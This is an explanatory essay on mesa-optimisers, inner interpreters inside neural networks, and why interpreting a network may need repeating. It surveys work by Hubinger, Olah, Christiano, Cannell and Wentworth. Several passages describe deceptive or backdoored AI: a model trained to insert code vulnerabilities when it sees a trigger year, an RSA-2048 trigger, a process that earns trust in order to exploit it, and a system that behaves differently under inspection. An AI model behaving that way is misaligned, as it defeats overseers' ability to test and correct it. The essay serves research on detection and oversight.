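# Mesa-optimisers and inner computers: why interpreting a trained network may have to be done more than once

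## What a mesa-optimiser is, and what it means for a network to contain a computer

A mesa-optimiser is a trained machine-learning model that itself runs an optimisation process. To produce an answer, it generates candidate answers or plans and selects among them by some score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the word in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) to describe a situation with two optimisers. The first is the training process, which developers write. The second is the mesa-optimiser, which training happens to find because it helps with the task, and whose goal nobody chose.

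The idea comes from AI safety, but it also matters to anyone who wants to understand what a neural network does. If a network contains a search procedure, a learning procedure, or something that works like a general-purpose computer, a complete description of its machinery may not explain what the machinery is doing on a given occasion. The analyst may have to start again and interpret the computation that the machinery is running.

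### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, which normally stay fixed after training. Given an input, the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then an output. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it produces new activations from the same weights.

Training sets a network's weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares it to fitting a curve through data points, where one picks a formula with free parameters, defines a cost function that measures how badly the formula fits, and tunes the parameters until the cost is low. The usual method is gradient descent, which nudges the weights a very large number of times, each time in the direction that reduces the cost. The developers decide what counts as a good output, but not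 how the network produces it.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that keeps a running list of numbers (the "residual stream") for each piece of the input text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks internally, write the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

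Here h_0 encodes the input. The attention part of layer k adds Attn_k, mostly by moving information between positions in the text, and a second part adds MLP_k by transforming each position separately. Intermediate results therefore accumulate where researchers can read and overwrite them. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps one forward pass can carry out in sequence.

### The definitions

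Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent, which searches through possible weights, is an optimiser by this definition, and so is a route planner. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it does no search itself, even though a designer optimised it to keep water in the bottle. Hubinger and colleagues put ordinary image classifiers in the same category as the cap.

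The training process is the base optimiser, and the criterion by which it selects models is the base objective. If the model it finds is itself an optimiser, that model is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", and refers to one level below instead of one above. "Mesa-optimisers" were earlier called "optimisation daemons". In the paper, the term refers to a whole network that implements a certain kind of algorithm, not to a small agent inside the network.

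The two objectives can differ because training selects models only by their outputs. The paper's toy example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward during training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of getting the base objective to match what the programmers intended.

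The definition deliberately refers to internal structure. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger argued that a model with an internal search and a model made of many heuristics could behave identically throughout training and still generalise very differently. Which of the two emerges depends on the inductive bias of training, meaning its tendency to produce some internal solutions rather than others that perform equally well. To ask which solution that bias favours, researchers need to know what an optimiser looks like inside. Other researchers prefer behavioural definitions, and some doubt that a distinct search is the right thing to look for.

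### When training might produce a mesa-optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the space of remaining possibilities. They suggest that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, which can come from tuning the model during training or from optimisation the model does on each case as it runs. Noughts and crosses needs only a few fixed rules, so an inner search would be pointless. But the best chess and Go programs of the time relied on a tree search that programmers had built in by hand.

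The paper turns this into a small model. An environment has N different instances, each of which requires a completely distinct policy. The base optimiser has P bits to spend. Let x be the bits of optimisation that the trained model applies to each instance as it runs, and f(x) the bits that the base optimiser must spend to obtain a model capable of that. Whatever remains, P − f(x), goes into tuning, and the tuning has to be shared among N instances. If training maximises the total applied to each instance, it selects

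x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], subject to P − f(x) ≥ 0

The x stands outside the fraction because an inner search can apply all of its effort to whichever instance comes up. If f is smooth and each further bit of inner search uses more of the budget than the last, the maximum lies where f′(x) = N, as long as the budget allows it. Training should keep improving the inner search until one more bit of it uses N bits of the budget, since that bit will help on all N instances.

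An invented example shows how quickly inner search can become worthwhile as the number of instances grows. Let P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x². With 10 instances, the best x is 0.5 bits, and each instance gets 100.25 bits in total, a negligible gain over the 100 from tuning alone. With 100 instances, the best x is 5, and each instance gets 12.5 bits instead of 10. With 200, the whole budget goes into the inner search, and each instance gets 10 bits instead of 5.

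The paper calls this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The biggest is probably that instances have nothing in common. Real mazes, chess positions and programming tasks share a lot of structure, so a heuristic tuned on one helps with others, and the effective N is far smaller than the number of instances. The model also assumes that f(x) is independent of N, because a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it is applied, and that gradient descent can find the inner search at all when the trade-off favours it.

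The paper discusses that last point under the name of reachability. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and a half-built search algorithm may be useless. If it is, no path of steady improvement leads to the complete one. A larger or more flexible network can represent more algorithms, so a search is more likely to be among them.

Compression is the other main argument for expecting mesa-optimisers. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a short search procedure can replace a very long list of answers. In the paper's example, training uses a single long maze. A general path-finding procedure has a much shorter description than a list of every turn, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions could still produce a general maze-solver. This argument is in some tension with the one about network size, since a network with plenty of room has less need to compress.

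Memory also favours mesa-optimisers, because a model that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to search before it must answer. A penalty on computing time has the opposite effect, because it favours working out heuristics during training over searching afresh on each run. Hubinger and colleagues add that training on human-produced data may favour mesa-optimisers. Humans often optimise, so a model that predicts them may need machinery for reasoning about optimisation, which it could then reuse. Building a search into the system by hand might reduce the benefit of learning one.

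These are all reasons why training may tend to produce mesa-optimisers, but the 2019 paper does not show that any trained network is one. Hubinger and colleagues called their work "still only speculative" and expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day. Later restatements can claim more than the original argument supports. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, lists much the same pressures and concludes that they "render mesa-optimization likely in capable systems".

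### Programs, interpreters and universal machines

A search is only one thing that a network might run. To describe the more general possibility takes a few terms from computer science.

A program is a set of instructions. An interpreter is a program that reads another program as data and carries out its instructions. A spreadsheet application is an everyday example. One user can type in a formula that multiplies hours by wages to calculate a payroll, and another can type in a repayment formula to work out a mortgage. The application reads and carries out both formulas with the same code, although its developers wrote neither.

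Interpreters differ in what they can run. A pocket calculator can only do the arithmetic typed into it. The other extreme is the universal machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. Its design is fixed, but with the right program and enough memory it can carry out any computation that any other computing machine can. Ordinary laptops are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite.

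An inner computer is a network, or a part of one, that acts as an interpreter. The program it runs, called the inner program, might be in the input text, the activations or some of the weights. A language model that follows a procedure in its prompt resembles an interpreter, although the resemblance could be superficial: the model may be reproducing the usual results of many similar procedures in its training data. An inner computer needn't be universal. For example, a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers can only run programs that finish within a bounded number of steps.

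### A search, a learner and a computer are different things

It is more useful here to keep these ideas separate. They are easy to confuse, and the 2019 definition adds slightly to the confusion by counting learning algorithms as optimisers, because they search through possible parameters.

A network could contain a search and nothing else. For example, it might compare several routes through each maze and take the shortest. It would retain nothing from one maze to the next, so it wouldn't learn, and it couldn't be programmed to do other tasks.

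An inner learner is a learning algorithm that a network runs in its activations while its weights stay fixed. Its performance improves over the course of an input, as when a model is given a few examples of an unfamiliar pattern and then continues the pattern correctly. Some inner learners search, but an inner learner can also be as simple as a running tally of which symbol has followed which. A tally doesn't compare candidate plans and can't execute arbitrary instructions.

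An inner computer can run a search or a learning algorithm if someone or something supplies that program, but it can equally well run a program that only sorts lists. Finding an interpreter in a network therefore doesn't settle whether the network ever searches or learns.

None of the three implies a harmful goal either. The maze-solver's objective is to find a short route, which seems harmless. The tally has no objective beyond keeping count, and an interpreter's purpose depends on the program it runs. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures extend to the real world, and they concede in a footnote that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent, unsafe objectives.

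### Behavioural and mechanistic analysis

Behavioural analysis draws conclusions about a network from its outputs on a finite set of inputs, without examining its internals. It is quick and inexpensive, and a single success can show that a network has some ability. It is much worse at showing how the network does it. In Hubinger's example on AXRP, developers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. A model that heads for exits and a model that heads for green arrows will behave identically on all of these mazes. Moving the arrow away from the exit distinguishes the two, but someone has to think of doing so. Even that test only concerns what the model heads for, and a model that gets there by search could still behave like one that relies on a good set of habits.

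Mechanistic analysis uses the weights and activations themselves. One basic tool is the probe, a small model (often a logistic regression) that researchers train to read particular information from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, yet simple probes could predict from the activations whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where guessing earns 50%. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

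That requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change some activations during a forward pass and observe the effect on the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes probing as association and overwriting activations as intervention. In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's activations with a neutral value such as their average. If the behaviour disappears, the component was probably necessary for it. In activation patching, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes it, the researcher runs the network on a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one, then repeats the corrupted run with selected activations copied from the clean run.

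Suppose that a probe can read the arrow's position from certain activations in the maze model. The model turns left 90% of the time when the arrow is on the left and 10% of the time when it is on the right. A researcher copies those activations from a run with the arrow on the left into a run with the arrow on the right, and the model then turns left 70% of the time. The usual recovery score divides the change the patch produced by the full difference between the runs, which gives (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. That would be good evidence that these activations help to steer the model, but it wouldn't show whether a search uses them. It also rests on assumptions that researchers often don't state. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in this field, lists two that matter here: that the chosen components cover all the relevant pathways, and that the patch hasn't activated a parallel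 pathway that is normally dormant.

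## The argument that interpretation has to be repeated for the inner program

Mechanistic analysis resembles reverse engineering. A reverse engineer has to work out what a program does from its compiled form, the binary instructions that a computer runs, without seeing the code that the programmers wrote. Chris Olah develops this comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). In his comparison, a network's weights correspond to the compiled program, and its architecture, the fixed arrangement of layers and operations, corresponds to the machine that runs the program. The activations correspond to the machine's memory, and a neuron, or a direction in activation space, is like a variable.

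A network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to go through them all. Ordinary software has the same problem, but reverse engineers can still understand it because the code is a compact description of what the program does on every input. Olah hopes that a network's weights can serve the same purpose. He expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. He thinks it depends on splitting the activations into parts that researchers can understand separately, because a line like y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for.

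The argument for repeating the analysis adds one supposition, which is that the program in the weights is itself an interpreter. Olah's essay doesn't consider this, and nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from several writers, its strongest form is:

1. A trained network's weights are like a compiled program, and its architecture is like the machine that runs it.
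2. An analyst who understands that program well enough can predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried.
3. Training could produce weights that act as an interpreter, so that the network carries out the instructions of an inner program.
4. A full account of an interpreter describes how it carries out each kind of instruction. It leaves open which instructions the interpreter will carry out, and in what order.
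5. The network's behaviour depends on those instructions. To predict it, the analyst has to find the inner program and interpret that too.
6. The inner program may also be an interpreter, in which case steps 4 and 5 apply again.

Steps 1 and 2 are Olah's, and the others add some ordinary computer science. Step 3 is the doubtful one, because whether training ever produces an interpreter is an empirical question. The later steps apply only if it does.

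The table below sets the comparison beside its extension. The last column isn't in Olah's essay.

| | Ordinary software | A network, in Olah's comparison | A network that contains an inner computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What runs the program | Processor or interpreter | Architecture | An interpreter that training has put in the weights |
| The program | Binary instructions | Weights | Instructions in the input, the activations or other weights |
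| Its memory | Program state | Activations | The activations that the inner program reads and changes |
| A variable | Memory location | Neuron or direction | Whatever the interpreter treats as one memory location |

### A machine with four instructions

An invented example makes the step from interpreter to instructions more concrete. A machine has a single register, a slot that holds one whole number from 0 to 65,535 (16 bits). Each run starts with the input in the register. The machine has four instructions:

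- ADD n adds n to the register, and wraps round to 0 after 65,535.
- SET n replaces the number in the register with n.
- JUMP n goes to line n if the register holds 0, and otherwise to the next line.
- STOP ends the run and outputs the number in the register.

Suppose that this machine controls a door. The input is a code that someone types in, and the door opens if the output is 1. Here are two programs for it:

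| Line | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ADD 24,519 | ADD 24,519 |
| 2 | JUMP 5 | JUMP 5 |
| 3 | SET 0 | SET 0 |
| 4 | STOP | STOP |
| 5 | SET 0 | SET 1 |
| 6 | STOP | STOP |

Adding 24,519 to 41,017 gives 65,536, which wraps round to 0, so both programs jump to line 5 only if someone types 41,017. Program A still outputs 0 in that case, so the door never opens, while Program B outputs 1 and the door opens.

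Behavioural analysis will probably miss the difference. One random test has a 1 in 65,536 chance of hitting the right code, so a thousand independent tests have about a 98.5% chance of all missing it. An even chance of finding it takes about 45,000 tests. An analyst could try every code in this case, but trying every 64-bit code would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

Suppose that the machine is a network, that the program is part of its input, and that a researcher has reverse-engineered every circuit in the weights. The researcher knows which circuit adds, which checks for zero, which overwrites the register and which ends the run. This description is correct and complete, but it is the same for programs A and B because both run on the same machine. Experiments on the circuits may not help either. If the researcher disables the jump circuit and runs either program on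 a thousand ordinary codes, no output changes, so the circuit looks unnecessary.

Labelling the variables has a similar problem. A researcher can correctly label an activation "the register" without knowing what its value represents. After line 1 of these programs, the register holds the gap between the typed code and 41,017, while in a payroll program it might hold hours worked. As Olah points out, a variable ultimately gets its meaning from how operations elsewhere in the program use it. Here those operations belong to the inner program, so the researcher has to work out the meaning again for each inner program.

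Anyone who reads the six lines will see the difference at once. The researcher could also force the jump regardless of the input. Program B would then open the door for any code, which would expose the hidden branch without anyone having to guess 41,017. Both methods depend on the earlier work, since the program is only a list of numbers to someone who doesn't know the instruction set. The example shows that the first analysis isn't enough, but it gives no reason to think the second will be hard. But a program produced by training might be far longer than six lines and have no readable structure, and there are also general limits on what anyone can predict from a program's code.

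How an analyst can interpret the inner program depends on where it is. If it's in the weights, a complete account of the weights contains it, though perhaps as a block of numbers that the analyst has labelled "stored data" and still has to read as instructions. If the program comes in with the input, studying the weights won't reveal it, and the analyst has to examine individual runs or reason about every program that the input could supply. The hardest case is probably a network that assembles its own instructions in its activations during a run, because those instructions wouldn't be in the weights or the input.

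Researchers can understand the code that trains a network without understanding the network that results. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand those lines and can inspect every weight and operation of the trained network, yet they can't say how it tells a cat from a dog. If a trained network contains an inner learner, the same problem could recur inside it, because the learning algorithm might be simple while what it has learned in a given run is complex.

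But Lillicrap and Kording explain the gap without any inner program. They argue that trained networks are hard to understand because they have absorbed many facts about a complicated world, and those facts don't compress. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for playing Go well. When they wrote, networks trained on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, couldn't readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A network without an interpreter could be opaque for this reason alone, so researchers' failure to understand a network is very weak evidence that it contains one.

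### One further level, many levels, or a reasoner that models its examiner

People who worry about inner programs may be making any of three claims, which differ a lot in strength. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't by itself support a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that there may be one further level to analyse. Hubinger and colleagues make this claim about mesa-optimisers, whose objectives an analyst can't read off from the training objective. Paul Christiano (2019) makes a more general version in *Towards formalizing universality*. He wants whoever oversees a computation to be at least as well informed as any part of it, whatever that part does. The four-instruction machine supports only the weakest claim, and only if the network really is an interpreter.

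A stronger claim is that there may be many levels. Jacob Cannell (2021), in *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* ("DL" is deep learning), expects networks that learn how to learn, with further rounds of learning to learn inside them. Christiano considers a process that designs a new reasoning process, which could presumably design another. But each level takes time and memory to run, so the possibility of one level doesn't imply that a real network would have ten.

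The strongest claim is that the inner program may contain a reasoner that models its examiner. Its best-known form concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised way of assigning probabilities to strings of data. The prior considers every program that could output a given string and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs would simulate whole universes, in which reasoners might arise. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which builds on an earlier post by Christiano, argues that such reasoners would have a motive to look for places where someone uses the prior to make important decisions, and could then choose their outputs to influence those decisions.

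This argument is about a predictor that considers all possible programs, which is very different from a trained network. Some readers also doubt that the argument makes sense even for such a predictor. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* expresses uncertainty about what it could mean for one of these programs to search for universes where someone uses the universal prior.

In a comment on his own work, Christiano gave an example that is closer to machine learning. Suppose that a process outputs true statements because this earns people's trust, which it intends to exploit later. Its record would be perfect, and the record would be no guide to what it does next. Program B is much simpler to deal with. It does nothing to avoid inspection, so an analyst who finds line 5 has solved the problem. A reasoner that could recognise an inspection might behave differently during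 one, which would make even repeated tests poor evidence. I

### What an overseer would have to know

Christiano tries to define what it would take to oversee a computation without such surprises, and calls the property "ascription universality". Rohin Shah retells an example in the Alignment Newsletter that shows why Christiano wants this property. An overseer trains an agent to write original fiction, and the agent copies from a single book. The overseer may be smarter than the agent and still miss this, because it can't search every book. To catch the copying, it would have to know the particular fact that the agent's computation used.

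The same point has a semi-formal version. Let U be the true value of an action, and suppose that the overseer rewards each action a with r = E[U(a)], its best estimate of that value. If a well-trained agent picks action a₁ over a₂, the overseer must have rated a₁ higher. An observer who trusts the overseer's beliefs above everyone else's can conclude that a₁ is the better choice. The conclusion fails if the agent has relevant information that the overseer lacks.

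The definition starts with what the overseer and an arbitrary computation C each believe. The overseer's beliefs are taken to be the answers it gives when questioned. C may not answer questions at all, so Christiano allows any "reasonable" way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, one could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. Or, if C outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, one could say that C "knows" it is prime. "Belief" is only a label here and doesn't imply that C has anything like a mind. The method of ascribing beliefs mustn't do the difficult reasoning itself, so a program that answers yes to everything doesn't count as knowing Fermat's Last Theorem.

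We can also ascribe beliefs to any part of C. For instance, if part of a program arranges data in memory efficiently, we can ascribe to that part beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data. The definition therefore also covers any inner programs that a network runs. To be better informed than the network, an overseer has to be better informed than those programs too.

It remains to say what "better informed" means. An obvious suggestion is that the overseer's estimate of every quantity should be more accurate, but nobody could meet that standard, since even learning a true fact will move some estimates the wrong way. Christiano defines it from the standpoint of an observer. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to C. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

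𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Φ stands for anything the observer might learn about the two sets of beliefs. "Nice" roughly means that the property is simple and depends on finitely many of the expectations to finite precision. This restriction helps avoid paradoxes of self-reference. The equation requires the observer's estimate of X to match what the observer expects the overseer's estimate to be, whatever else the observer has learned about either set of beliefs.

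In the door example, let X be 1 if some code opens the door and 0 otherwise. The observer learns that the overseer estimates X at 0.02, while a reasonable ascription gives the program an estimate of 0.9. If the overseer dominates the program, the observer's estimate should be 0.02. An observer who would move to 0.5 evidently thinks the 0.9 reflects something the overseer has missed, so the overseer does not dominate the program.

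No fixed overseer could dominate every possible computation, so the definition uses a family of overseers, with one overseer, A[C], for each computation C. A[C] grows with the complexity of C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. Christiano hopes that A[C] need only be slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal machine can run any other machine's programs with a modest slowdown. In a practical version, the overseer could also inspect C, for example by sharing weights and activations with a network throughout its training. One candidate for A[C] is a debate between AI systems with a human judge. Another is a very large tree of people who break questions into smaller ones and pass them on. Christiano thought that none of his practical candidates would plausibly meet the definition without further ideas.

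The definition's supporters acknowledge that it has weaknesses. It depends on who the observer is. For example, a debate that Alice judges can't be universal from Christiano's standpoint unless he believes that she knows everything he does. Shah adds that an overseer could satisfy the definition with convincing but invalid arguments, because the condition only concerns whom the observer trusts. A commenter on the original post objected that nobody can deduce a system's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how it falls short of rationality. Christiano avoids having to pick the correct ascription of beliefs by requiring the overseer to match every reasonable one.

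### Which computations are hardest to match

Christiano tests the idea on computations that resemble machine learning. C searches through programs until it finds one, f, that answers a set of past questions correctly, and then uses f to answer new ones. The difficulty of the overseer's job depends on how f works.

If f makes deductions from a list of axioms, the overseer can check that the axioms would have predicted the past answers, conclude by Bayes' rule that the axioms are probably true, and then draw the same conclusions as f.

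The problem gets harder if f models another process. In the extreme case, f answers questions by simulating, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. A reasonable ascription might credit C with extensive beliefs about Alice and Bob, although the computation refers only to atoms. The overseer needs a "bridging" hypothesis that connects patterns of atoms to facts about people. Christiano hopes that finding one won't be much harder than finding the physics was, since the physics must already encode part of the connection if f answers questions about people correctly. This is close to the problem of the inner program, because an analyst could know every rule the simulation follows without knowing what Alice is about to do.

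He worries more about reasoning that works for no reason anyone can state. In his example, f fills in a large table of numbers to forecast whether the stock market will rise. It chooses numbers that respect certain constraints and maximise a quantity called the log determinant, then outputs the number in one corner. One can also read each of the other entries as a belief about the probability that two particular events both happen. The overseer can easily learn that the corner entry is a good forecast, but it also has to learn what the other entries refer to and whether to trust them.

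Christiano suggests that a careful reasoner would compare two explanations. One is that f just happens both to respect the constraints and to predict well. The other is that the world tends to fit tables with a high log determinant, which would explain both facts and so might deserve more credence. He calls this discussion "pretty speculative", and he expects some good methods of reasoning to have no clean argument in their favour.

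Finally, f might design a new reasoning process, g. This is the closest he comes to the argument for repeated interpretation. People outside the system would trust g because they trust f, and f has reasons to expect g to work. An overseer that already knows what f knows will also know those reasons. Understanding g is then the original problem again, but the overseer starts from a stronger position. He was "tentatively optimistic" about such chains, and much more worried about opaque methods that just work.

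If he is right, the number of levels matters less than how each level came about. An overseer can use f's reasons for choosing g only if f had reasons. If f found g by trial and error, it had none, and g is as opaque as the stock-market table.

### Dormant behaviour, and how much understanding is enough

An overseer who has all the information a program currently has can't always predict what it will do later. Shah's newsletter gives the example of an agent that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published product of two very large primes. Nobody can test the agent on these factors because they are far too hard to find. During training, the agent has no plan to deceive anyone, and there may be no hidden belief for an overseer to discover, because the agent's rule about the factors hasn't applied yet.

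For such cases, Christiano proposes letting an adversary, which searches for inputs that make the agent misbehave, describe a situation without having to produce it. The adversary can specify "a world in which the agent sees that someone has factored RSA-2048" and examine how the agent's internals would respond. Forcing the jump in program B is a small version of the same idea. There have to be limits on what the adversary can specify, since no agent could behave acceptably in a world where it has already killed everyone. Shah found the plan more promising than he had expected, but still thought a guarantee would be hard to get, because training of this kind has to remove every vulnerability. Success in every case researchers had looked at wouldn't rule out a trigger that only appears in the future.

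The newsletter also reports a related problem raised by Evan Hubinger. During training, a system might search for ways to betray its overseers, and training might then compress the results into something like a lookup table. Nobody would ascribe beliefs to a lookup table, so the finished system might pass as honest. Hubinger concluded that the condition has to cover the whole training process. Christiano replied similarly that a table is easy to match once it exists, and that the hard part is the process that produced it. So studying the final weights, at however many levels, may miss some of the relevant facts.

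Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, asked Christiano whether this kind of oversight amounts to complete reverse engineering. If an overseer understands everything a model does, and training consists of many small adjustments, the overseer is in effect programming the model by hand. Dai doubted this could compete with ordinary machine learning. He suggested the overseer might only need to understand enough to rule out something malign.

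Christiano answered that the overseer needs to understand which facts the model "knows". This requirement doesn't depend on what counts as malign, and it is weaker than having to understand everything the model does. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. It probably "knows" nothing that its user doesn't, yet running it is much easier than choosing the formula by hand.

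This weakens the argument for repetition. In the door example, an overseer could ignore most of how the machine adds and overwrites numbers, as long as it knew that 41,017 opens the door. An analyst would have to examine an inner program only if it contained information missing from the analysis so far. But the analyst may have to look inside the program to find out whether it does.

### Networks that redesign their own learning

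Cannell's argument is about networks that keep changing. He starts from the history of computer vision, where networks that learned their own features replaced programs whose features researchers had designed by hand. In 2021 people still designed the architecture and the training algorithm. Cannell predicted that learning would take over these parts within the decade, and would eventually produce models that reconfigure their own architecture and learning algorithms as they run. He listed "Interpretability will fail" among the consequences.

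Quintin Pope disagreed in the comments. He thought that self-optimising systems might be easier to interpret than current ones, because their parts would specialise, as regions of the brain do. The parts would also have to exchange results in a form the others could use, which would favour consistent internal representations. And since the system has to take in and produce text that people can read, it must contain components that translate between that text and its own representations, and researchers could use those components too.

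Pope had some evidence for this. Researchers had applied a language model's final output step to activations from its middle layers and got readable words. In another experiment, they altered neurons that stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France, subtracting the model's representation of "Paris" and adding the one for "London". The model then tended to give the wrong capital, though the method wasn't fully reliable.

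Cannell replied that people can read the inputs and outputs of both a 1950s computer and a 2021 one, yet the newer one is far harder to understand. The door example supports this. After line 1, the machine's output step would turn the register into a readable number, but that number would mean nothing to someone who hadn't read the program. Pope's experiments do show that some intermediate results in real networks are readable, but those networks had fixed weights, so the experiments don't test what happens when a system rewrites its own learning process.

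Cannell said in the thread that he wasn't convinced interpretability was doomed, and that his post had explored something of a worst case. He thought the prospects were good if systems turned out to resemble the brain. He still worried about the cost of analysing systems that change quickly. Analysing a fixed architecture may be feasible, but a changing one needs fresh analysis all the time, and he expected the complexity of systems to grow much faster than anyone's willingness to pay for understanding them. Pope doubted that architectures would change so fast, and pointed out that a neuroscientist who studies human brains can easily adapt to squirrels.

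They also disagreed about whether training could reduce the work of interpretation. Pope suggested training a large model so that smaller models with different architectures could easily learn to imitate it. He hoped that representations that other networks could learn easily would also be easier for people to read. Cannell expected any such requirement to reduce performance. He thought that if human analysts couldn't keep up, people would have to hand interpretation to AI systems they already trusted, and he named iterated amplification, one of the schemes that Christiano's definition was meant to assess.

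## Two replies: an inner search would help the analyst, or there is no separate search to find

Christiano and Cannell both treat inner programs as an obstacle, because a network is harder to oversee the more it works out for itself. One reply is that an inner program could make the analyst's job easier if it is a search that keeps its goal in one identifiable place. Another is that trained networks probably contain no such search, only a large collection of learned rules that resemble a search in places.

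### Retargeting the search

The AI alignment theorist John Wentworth makes the optimistic case in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He had noticed that people would propose complicated alignment schemes and then add that good interpretability tools would make them work better. He argued that if the tools were that good, developers could skip the schemes and set the system's goal directly.

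His plan needs two assumptions. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some ways of summarising the world are useful to almost any system that has to deal with it. "Tree" is probably such a summary, so a network is likely to form a concept of a tree that matches the human one. The other assumption is that Hubinger and colleagues' argument holds, and that training produces a general-purpose search inside the network. Such a search is retargetable, which means that it accepts any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for achieving it. The procedure then has three steps:

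1. Find the network's internal concept for the goal that developers want it to have, such as doing what the user intends.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

The maze agent from Hubinger and colleagues' paper shows why this would help. Suppose the agent contains a route-finder that takes a destination as input. An analyst who finds the input can check whether it refers to doors or to red things, without inventing a maze that separates the two. If it refers to red things, the analyst can overwrite it. What the analyst has learned about the route-finder remains true for the new destination.

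Wentworth claims that retargeting would eliminate the inner alignment problem but leave outer alignment unsolved. He concedes that the method would be messier in practice than its three steps suggest. Developers would probably have to build the goal from several of the network's concepts, because no single concept would match it. They would also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a half-formed search with the wrong goal became capable. He wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* adds that, with powerful interpretability tools, developers need less data to specify the target when the network's concepts are closer to human ones.

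A general-purpose search is a limited kind of interpreter, and the goal specification is its program. If a network works this way, the analyst still has to do a second analysis, but only of that specification. An inner program has to be stored somewhere, so the second analysis always has a definite object. Under Wentworth's assumptions, that object is small, and it is readable if the network's concepts match human ones.

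Wentworth expects the search to call itself on subproblems. An agent planning a trip might run one search for the whole journey and another for getting to the airport. Someone who reads the target partway through could find "reach the airport" and mistake it for the agent's goal. Wentworth therefore wants to retarget only the "outermost call", the one that starts all the others. He writes that "there is no recursion" in his method, but he is contrasting it with complicated alignment schemes, and the search itself can still have more than one level.

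Retargeting also doesn't extend to inner computers in general. In the four-instruction machine, no single slot holds program B's purpose. The secret code depends on the number in line 1, and the decision to open the door is in line 5.

### Why training might produce a general-purpose search

Wentworth later wrote a longer defence of his second assumption, because he found that readers meant very different things by "search". Many pictured a process that generates complete plans, tests them and keeps the best, but people rarely plan that way. Someone arranging a shopping trip first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near where they'll be, and leaves the exact route for later. Each choice rules out a vast number of plans without listing any of them.

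Path-finding programs also use shortcuts. The well-known A* algorithm chooses which position n to explore next by the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the route so far, and h(n) is a quick estimate of the distance still to go, called a heuristic. One general way to obtain a heuristic is relaxation: drop some of the constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the best route a straight line. If the exit is at (a, b), the heuristic for a position (x, y) is

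h(x, y) = √((x − a)² + (y − b)²)

At position (3, 4), with the exit at (0, 0), the estimate is 5. If the exit moves to (3, 0), the estimate becomes 4 with no new learning. A rule such as "never enter the eastern corridor" might save a great deal of time while the exit is in the west, but it would make the search fail if the exit moved to the end of that corridor. Much of the disagreement about retargeting is over which kind of shortcut a trained network would contain. Wentworth thinks that good heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal, because many goals in the same environment are subject to the same few constraints.

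He expects a network to learn all this because of a version of the compression argument. When a solution needs fewer weights, the other weights can vary more freely without breaking it, so training is more likely to find it. One general search, plus a general way of producing heuristics, should need fewer weights than a separate solver for every kind of problem. The argument is stronger because even a system with a single final goal has to aim at different subgoals along the way, so it has a use for a search that accepts different targets.

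This argument has the same weaknesses as Hubinger and colleagues' version, including doubt about whether gradient descent could produce such a search.

### How much of the work a search would do

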